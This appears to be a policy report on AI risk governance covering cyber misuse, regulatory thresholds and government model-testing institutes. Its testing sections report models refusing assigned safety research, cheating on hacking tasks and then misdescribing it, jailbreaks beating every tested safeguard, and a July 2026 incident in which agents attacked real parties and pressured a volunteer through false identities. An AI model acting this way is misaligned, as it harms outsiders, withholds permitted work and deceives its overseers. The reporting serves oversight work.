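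Reports of AI-assisted attacks are also increasing. The NCSC received more in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC found that the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools did make the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

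So far, there is better evidence that attackers are making more attempts than that AI has created a new class of attacker. The distinction hardly matters for ransomware, because a hospital loses its records either way. It matters a great deal for engineered pathogens, because very few people want to cause mass death, and the fear is that one of them will gain a skill that only specialists have had. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. That is some reassurance that AI won't lead many more people to want mass death, but it doesn't lessen the concern about the few who already do.

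### Whether safeguards keep up

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because safeguards and capabilities have no common unit of measurement.

One British measurement suggests that safeguards are improving. AISI's testers try to find "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's refusals. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. That compares well with a doubling every few months. Yet the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and a determined group could spend several hours finding a method, then reuse it or pass it on. Protection also varied between companies, so an attacker could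 choose the least protected model.

Users can also weaken the safeguards in open-weight models by retraining them. In October 2026, AISI studied protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects might not survive further training.

Defence depends on much besides the model's capability. A company can use the same model as its attackers to find flaws first, but it then has to repair them. The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A large bank might manage that, but a small hospital running software that its supplier no longer maintains probably cannot, however good the model that found the flaw. Defences could therefore improve quickly in some organisations and hardly at all in others, and attackers can look for the weaker ones.

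### From task length to expected harm

Suppose a parliament takes two years to pass a law on AI, and models can complete one-hour tasks when it starts. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, it will double six times, and models will be able to complete 64-hour tasks by the end of the two years. If it doubles every seven months, it will double about 3.4 times, and they will be able to complete tasks of about 11 hours. The drafters would have to write rules that made sense in both cases.

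*Illustration 2: a year of attacks.* Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the loss from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If attempts triple and the success rate rises to 20%, the expected harm is $60 million, or 60 times as much. A defence that then halves the success rate reduces the expected harm to $30 million, still 30 times the original.

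The 64 and the 60 are close only by coincidence. Task length affects the second calculation mainly through the chance of success, and the relationship is a curve. METR's method gives a curve of roughly this form, here with the slope chosen for easy arithmetic:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's 50% time horizon. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours, a model with a horizon of 12 minutes succeeds about 1% of the time. If the horizon becomes 64 times longer, or 12.8 hours, the model succeeds 39% of the time. Another 64-fold increase raises the success rate to 98%. The first increase multiplies the harm by about 39, and the second by only 2.5.

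The other factors don't follow such a curve. The number of attempts depends on price, motive and the fear of arrest, and the loss depends partly on whether the victim kept backups. Losses can also grow suddenly if thousands of organisations rely on the same vulnerable software, because discovering one flaw exposes them all. To estimate harm, a government also needs data on attackers and victims, which the task-length studies don't include.

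### Adoption, institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. If the same is true elsewhere, many harms from using AI at work will also arrive gradually, giving institutions time to respond.

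They also see a widening gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon take over AI research and improve itself explosively. The result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer ones.

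Slow adoption is a weaker defence against deliberate attacks. A hospital has to train staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators before it uses a new model, but a criminal can start using it immediately. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, concedes that attackers need no organisational adoption to cause harm. Adoption is also not always slow. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that its use is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks.

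For misuse, Kapoor and colleagues rely on resilience, which RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put much more effort into defences that work whoever built the model. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against attacks using American or Chinese models, and against storms. In the second illustration, resilience reduces both the chance that an attack succeeds and the loss when it does. It also avoids a weakness of one country restricting releases, which does not stop developers elsewhere.

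The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with much of the economic argument in AI as Normal Technology, but he thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers did not foresee. He believes this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. AI as Normal Technology argues in reply that such intervention would be more burdensome and less effective than resilience. It also says that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, and that the US federal government has become very slow at it. This is awkward for the argument, because the institutions that would have to prepare society are the ones its supporters most want to reform.

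ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* collected views from more than 50 experts, who could not fully agree on a definition. The OpenAI Foundation has nevertheless committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Without a definition, almost any security product or training course could count as resilience, and nobody could tell whether the money had made society more resilient.

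Resilience also depends on people being able to recover. A company can restore its files from a backup, and a city can get through a week without online benefits. People could not recover in the same way from a pandemic that killed a large part of the population, or from permanently losing the ability to stop an AI system. Preparation can help prevent such events or contain them early, but governments that take them seriously will also want some control over the models.

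### Putting numbers on extinction

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to putting any number on the risk of human extinction from AI. In September 2026 he said that a 10% chance was "not a mathematical result" and that such figures mislead the public by making a gut feeling look like a measurement, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

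Informed people's estimates of the risk differ widely because there are no past cases to count. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking personally, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones reports that most people in the same small community of safety researchers think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

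People who describe a risk in words instead of numbers are still guessing at its probability. One reader may take "reasonable chance" to mean 5% and another 40%, without discovering that they disagree. A minister who decides to spend nothing on preventing a catastrophe has also made a judgement about its probability, without having to defend it. A number at least lets people ask what it is based on and what would change it.

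These numbers are too rough for governments to calculate much from them. Multiplying a 10% guess by eight billion people gives a precise-looking death toll that is no more reliable than the guess. Shorter-range forecasts are more useful because events can prove them wrong. AISI's prediction that Zero Energy would outlast the models of 2026 proved wrong within the year, which showed its staff that they had underestimated the pace of progress. A forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance gets no such correction, because survival is the more likely outcome even if the forecast is right.

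### Acting before the evidence is clear

In the evidence dilemma, a government can act early on weak evidence or late on strong evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that governments may get convincing proof only when it is too late to act on it. Suppose a health minister had proposed replacing every hospital's unsupported computers in April 2026, after the first success on The Last Ones. An official could fairly have objected that the simulated network was small and weakly defended. By December that objection was much weaker, but waiting until then would have delayed the replacements by eight months.

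Early action also has downsides, and some are hard to see. For example, a rule that kept a useful model off the market would harm the patients the model might have helped, but those patients would be hard to identify.

Waiting is useful only if it produces better evidence, and sometimes it won't. A government that wanted to know how much AI is speeding up its own development could wait another year and still find the decisive evidence redacted. Officials who intend to wait have a strong reason to secure access to that evidence first. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the more alarmed researchers, also says the debate urgently needs much more and better concrete evidence.

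The dilemma is less severe for measures that would be worth having even if AI stopped improving, such as tested backups and quick repairs. Weak evidence is enough to justify these. Haigh notes that only the urgency of the NCSC's advice is new. Blocking a model's release does far more harm if the fear turns out to be wrong, so a government should want better evidence before it does so. It can also decide in advance what evidence would trigger a block, which is one purpose of thresholds.

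People who favour early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, concerns the environment. Under this version, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. By the same reasoning, officials should not put off protecting hospitals because they are unsure whether AI models can defeat a well-staffed security team.

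The principle leaves open how plausible a threat must be to count and how much a government should spend on preventing it. Judging whether a measure is "cost-effective" requires the same estimates of probability and harm that the parties were arguing about. A stronger version would require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, much as an aircraft maker must show that a design meets the rules. That would make developers responsible for producing the evidence, but someone would still have to decide how much is enough for a product with so many uses.

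The precautionary principle also does not settle which of two serious threats should take priority. If a model is good at finding software flaws, people who want to keep it from criminals and people who want engineers to have it can both appeal to precaution.

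## Setting the line at which duties begin

A government that wants developers to test dangerous models before release has to specify which models must be tested. Most AI models could not help anyone attack a power grid. If the duties covered every model, a university group with a small translation model would have to file the same paperwork as OpenAI, and officials would have less time to review OpenAI's. Lawmakers therefore set a threshold, a stated level of computing power, capability or risk at which the duties begin.

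A good threshold lets a developer tell in advance whether a model will cross it, and is hard to get under with a model that is just as dangerous. It should also track the danger closely. No threshold does this perfectly, so it should err toward the mistake that costs less. Suppose an assessment costs $1 million, and a dangerous model that escapes assessment has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage that the assessment would have prevented. The expected loss from missing that model is $100 million, so it would be worth assessing about 100 models to catch it. If the duty were instead to hold a model back for a year, each safe model caught by mistake would cost developers and their customers far more, and lawmakers would want a more precise threshold.

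California has written some of these standards into SB 53, its law on frontier models. State officials must review the law's definitions every year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

### Compute thresholds in current law

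Training compute is the most common measure for setting the line at which duties begin. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the AI Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning, so a developer should know before finishing a model that it will cross the line.

| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers can contest the classification; the Commission can add models below the line | Enforceable since August 2026 |
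| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The heaviest duties need annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test as California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | 10²⁶ FLOP or more | The AI must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace from most investigations and fines |

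The EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that any model above 10²⁵ FLOP has them, according to the text consolidated on 27 July 2026 and reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model's abilities do not amount to a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

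The European Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (weights) and the size and quality of the training data. The Commission considers that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents.

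The American state laws contain no equivalent power to add a model that falls below the line. But California's law and New York's (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) count more than the compute used in the first training run. They add the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (practising tasks and receiving rewards for success). Illinois adopted thresholds in July 2026 that closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

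New York first used computing costs to decide which developers were large, then switched to revenue in an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A revenue test spares start-ups, but a developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could train an extremely capable model and still avoid the heaviest duties. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, where they noted that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

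South Korea's test is the narrowest. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which must be met: compute, cutting-edge technology and a wide effect on fundamental rights. It is unclear how officials would apply the third to a model that is very good at hacking but makes no decisions about jobs or loans.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public, so they can cover a small model but may not cover a much larger one that a company uses only internally.

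### A model between the lines

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

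*Illustration 3: one model under several laws.* A developer trains a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The training compute is about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is nearly five times the EU threshold and less than half the American and Korean one.

If the developer offers this model in the EU, it must notify the Commission and either contest the presumption of systemic risk or accept the duties that come with it. According to a Commission document that PPC Land (2025) reproduces, these duties include evaluating the model, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. Mondaq (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 29 August 2026. In California, New York and South Korea, the same model triggers none of the duties for frontier or large-scale AI, however much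 the company earns.

Now suppose the developer spends another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁶, and the company becomes a frontier developer under California law. If its revenue is below $500 million, it has to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. Above that threshold, it also has to publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

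Outsiders would find this hard to check because many developers keep their parameter and token counts secret. If an outsider's guess at each count could be off by a factor of two in either direction, their estimate for the original model could fall anywhere between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They could tell that the model crosses the EU line, but not whether it crosses California's.

### Ways a dangerous model can stay below the line

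Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. The formula puts V3's training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU figure, yet the model rivalled leading American ones. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at first would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A new model with that ability would then fall below even the EU's line and be as dangerous as before, unless defences had improved.

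Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of getting answers from a model, which depends partly on chip prices and competition between suppliers, so the estimate does not imply an equal fall in training compute. The cost of use can fall even while training compute rises, because developers sometimes use extra training compute to make a small model good enough to replace a larger one that is more expensive to run.

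Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, which means using a large model, or its answers, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the amended definition of a frontier model no longer mentions them. The AI Act's recitals count compute used to generate training data, which covers some distillation. But a company that distils a rival's model by sending it millions of questions may not know how much compute went into the answers, and it has no reason to report them.

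Extra computing power at the time of use also lets a model reason for longer or try the same task many times, so it can do more without any change in its training compute. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular attack once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt is independent, and a criminal can afford 100. The chance of at least one success is about 10%. If the price falls 13-fold, the criminal can afford 1,300 attempts, and the chance rises to 73%. Epoch AI's figure therefore matters a great deal for misuse, although it isn't a measure of training compute. The Commission could designate a model that becomes dangerous in this way, while the American states would have to change their definitions.

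Compute thresholds can also miss fine-tuning by other people. California counts the compute a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but its definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that the person has used. Someone who downloads a frontier model and retrains it for a few hundred dollars would therefore seem to have no duties. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which the California State Assembly's analysis puts at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally make a company responsible for a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model in the illustration. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of either amount, so neither rule would cover the change that people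 worried about misuse probably fear most.

### Compute as a first filter

These weaknesses are serious if regulators rely on compute to decide which models are dangerous. They matter less if regulators use it only to decide which models should be examined first. A regulator can apply a compute filter before a model exists, without running dangerous experiments or arguing about how to prompt the model. The largest training runs are also a sensible place to look for abilities nobody has seen before.

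ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds blunt and would prefer oversight of how AI performs. But someone has to choose which models to examine, because testing every model would be extremely expensive. The EU's arrangement partly meets the objection, since evidence of a model's capabilities can override the compute figure in either direction. This works only if the Commission also examines models below the threshold. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

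Governments also disagree about where to set the threshold. France and Germany wanted the EU to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to cross it within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). July's consolidated text still set it at 10²⁵ operations. Leading companies can now exceed both that figure and 10²⁶. At its theoretical peak, a machine like xAI's Colossus could perform 10²⁵ operations in 14 hours and 10²⁶ in under six days.

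Whether the compute threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents it as a way to capture the most advanced models at a given time. For that purpose, it should rise as those models use more compute. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so the tenfold difference between the European and American figures is only about 18 months of growth. If the purpose is to catch every model that could help someone attack a hospital, more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. A model remains as capable after newer ones overtake it, but it may become less dangerous once hospitals have fixed the flaws it can find. The Commission mentions society's adaptation as a reason the list of models could change.

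Raising the line and actively designating dangerous models below it seems the best compromise for the EU. The AI Office would no longer have to examine dozens of ordinary models, but it would need to use some of the time saved to look for unusually dangerous small ones.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does. Companies have written most of the existing capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels, High and Critical. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help. Such a model would be dangerous regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

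It is less clear when a model has reached the threshold. Under a company's own framework, the company decides how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. California and New York have made these frameworks a legal duty, but a large developer still defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must publish its approach and follow it. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore comply by choosing lenient thresholds and keeping to them, though customers and journalists can compare its framework with those of its rivals.

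Governments have begun to use capability thresholds themselves, as the National Security Agency does with its classified benchmark. The EU's legal definition of high-impact capabilities also refers to benchmarks, and the Commission can add to these benchmarks as the technology changes.

Developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, and even then testers may miss an ability that users find later. Capability thresholds therefore need a safety margin. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. If officials tested models every six months and thought a model became dangerous once it could complete 20-hour attacks, they should act when a model can complete attacks of about eight hours. They would need a wider margin if progress sped up.

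### Thresholds for risk itself

Aviation regulators go further and limit the probability of harm. The FAA's guidance for large aircraft allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, one type of failure occurring at that rate would cause a crash about once every 20 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

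No government appears to have adopted a similar threshold for AI. California and New York come closest, because their laws specify the amount of harm. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. But the laws do not specify a probability, so one company could consider a one-in-1,000 chance material while another does not.

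The main reason is that nobody can measure the probability well enough. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 years, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without an accident. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by calculating the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. AI models have no parts with known failure rates. Copies of a model do not fail independently, because they share the same flaws. Attackers also look for the cases in which safeguards fail.

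Even in aviation, these calculations depend on assumptions. In its safety assessment of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a fault, but the crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed did not manage to.

Ministers may also have a political reason to prefer a word like "material" to a number. A minister who accepted a one-in-10,000 annual chance of 1,000 deaths would have to defend that number after a disaster, whereas "material" commits nobody to a specific level of risk. This is unfortunate, because a risk threshold could be useful long before anyone can measure compliance with it. Ministers could state how much risk they would accept, and specialists could then estimate which capabilities, with which safeguards, would probably exceed it. The estimates would be rough, but the public would know what level of safety the capability thresholds were meant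 to achieve.

### Making the leaders' thresholds usable

In September 2026, 22 political leaders proposed that a UN institution could bring governments together when AI systems cross certain "capability thresholds". They did not specify any thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Before governments could use such a threshold, they would have to agree on which test to use, who would run it, what score would count as crossing the threshold, and what would happen then.

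The test might be a simulated company network like AISI's Zero Energy. Publishing its details would let developers train their models to pass or fail it, but if the designers kept the details secret, other governments would have to trust the designers. The tester would need access to models before release, preferably with the safeguards off. The American and Chinese governments, whose companies build most of these models, have not signed the call.

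A numerical threshold has to specify the test conditions. Suppose a model crosses the threshold when it takes over the network within 24 hours in at least half its runs. Based on median times in AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) would have crossed it and GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) would not. With a 48-hour limit, both would have crossed it. Negotiators could easily spend months debating "capability" and leave the time limit to a technical annex, even though that limit would decide which models counted.

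The leaders did propose a consequence, a meeting of governments. They would still have to settle who calls the meeting, how soon it happens and whether the developer must wait for it. If the developer publishes the model's weights before then, nobody will be able to withdraw it.

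## Testing the models

A government that sets a threshold based on capability needs someone to test what a model can do. Developers run most of these tests. A few governments now also run their own, nearly always with the developer's permission, and a bad result seldom obliges anyone to act.

### An evaluation from start to finish

The testers and the developer first agree on access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. An agreement has to settle which version of the model the testers receive, how long they can use it, whether its safeguards will be on, and who may read the results. The version matters because a developer can keep training a model after sharing a copy, and may then release a slightly different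 model from the one officials tested.

The testers then choose what to look for. They may measure an ability, such as breaking into a computer network, or try to get past the model's safeguards. They may also study alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend when nobody is trying to misuse it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but the models often refused to do the research.

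Most of the skill in testing a model lies in drawing out its full ability, which specialists call elicitation. Testers work with the developer's filters switched off, give the model the tools a human attacker would have, and let it try many times. They also limit how much computing power it can use on each attempt. AISI found that raising this limit changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. If a model needs $200 of computing to break into a network and the testers stop it at $50, they will record a failure even though a criminal who spent $200 would get in.

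High scores also need checking, because models sometimes cheat. AISI gave five models hacking tasks with clear rules, and each model broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for the answers, which makes a model appear better at hacking than it is. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, so somebody has to read the records of what the models did.

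The developer usually gets the results first, so it can strengthen safeguards before release. The public may get a summary, a long technical report or nothing. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to a UK government factsheet.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI does not approve or ban models. The developer decides how to respond to AISI's findings. If AISI told a company that a model could take over a hospital's network, the company could still release the model days later, though it would be taking a large commercial and legal risk and most companies would probably wait.

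### Britain's institute

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government started it with £100 million in 2023. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

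AISI's money and staff help to explain why American companies let a foreign government examine unreleased models. AISI can tell developers things that their own staff have missed, and it can't fine anyone. Its publications don't suggest that it goes easy on the companies it depends on. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But people outside AISI can't tell what it has left unpublished.

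### The United States and the order of June 2026

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and took its present name in June 2025. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in 2024, far less than the British budget. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

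In 2026 the White House gave the most important decision to an intelligence agency. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that President Trump signed on 2 June, agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it. The process has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
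2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

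The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait much longer. Officials cannot use this part of the order to require a licence, permit or clearance for any model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

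The order also set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures may prove more useful than the testing, since discovering that a model can break into hospitals' systems does little good unless somebody fixes the software.

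The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as NIST. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the secret threshold with the EU's published criteria. An American developer cannot look up the threshold and has to ask whether its model meets it.

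The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders know its contents only from leaks. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), relaying Axios, describes a review that covers closed models but exempts open-source ones. The government would keep the models in secure environments, and the companies' employees would face limits on using them for the 30 days. If the exemption is real, the review leaves out the models that are hardest to withdraw after release.

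It is also unclear how voluntary the process is. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Many of these companies want government contracts, and the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The order has no criteria for choosing those partners, which makes such abuse easier to commit and harder to prove.

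### China's testers

Chinese law requires a company to assess its model's safety and file the result with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The standards committee TC260 specifies that the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and that at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer. Officials can question the model themselves before they allow the service to launch.

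These tests mostly check a model's outputs, including on political topics, so a model that is very good at hacking could pass them all. Other bodies study more extreme risks, and nearly all have ties to the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of hacking, biological knowledge and loss of control. In February 2025, several of these bodies and some universities formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent China in dealings with foreign institutes. The association does not have a large testing staff of its own.

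Unlike AISI, Chinese regulators can stop a service from launching. There is little public evidence that they use this power to check for dangerous abilities before a developer publishes a model's weights.

### Smaller institutes and their network

| Country | Testing body | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, since February 2024 | A government-funded IT agency |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, since 2024 | Nanyang Technological University |
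| Canada | AI Safety Institute, since November 2024 | The federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, since November 2024 | A state electronics research institute |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025 | A network of universities and other partners |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | The federal industry department |

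Most of these bodies are much smaller than AISI. They mainly develop methods and guidance, and test models that are already public. They can still do useful work that the larger institutes might neglect, such as checking whether a model's safeguards hold in Malay or Telugu.

Ten members founded an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India did not join. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the United Kingdom and the United States had already done with their own institutes. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice.

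The network's joint tests have produced more lessons about testing than about particular models. In the first, held in 2024, institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method changed the scores. In the second, which covered ten languages, safeguards and the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers both varied by language. The third, published in July 2025, dealt with agents that might leak private information, commit fraud or attack computers.

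This work is slow but necessary, because if two institutes get different scores from the same model, their governments cannot agree that it has crossed a risk threshold. However, the joint tests did not give smaller members access to frontier models before release. Bilateral tests have revealed more. In July 2026 the British and American institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Testers can examine an open-weight model without permission, but only after its release, when anyone can download it.

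### The July 2026 test

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. It had also pressed the project's maintainer, a volunteer with no part in the test, to accept the code through false identities it had created. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

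AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test meant to compare two simulated networks. In ten of 122 runs across seven models, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also arranged for the developers' hacking filters to be switched off.

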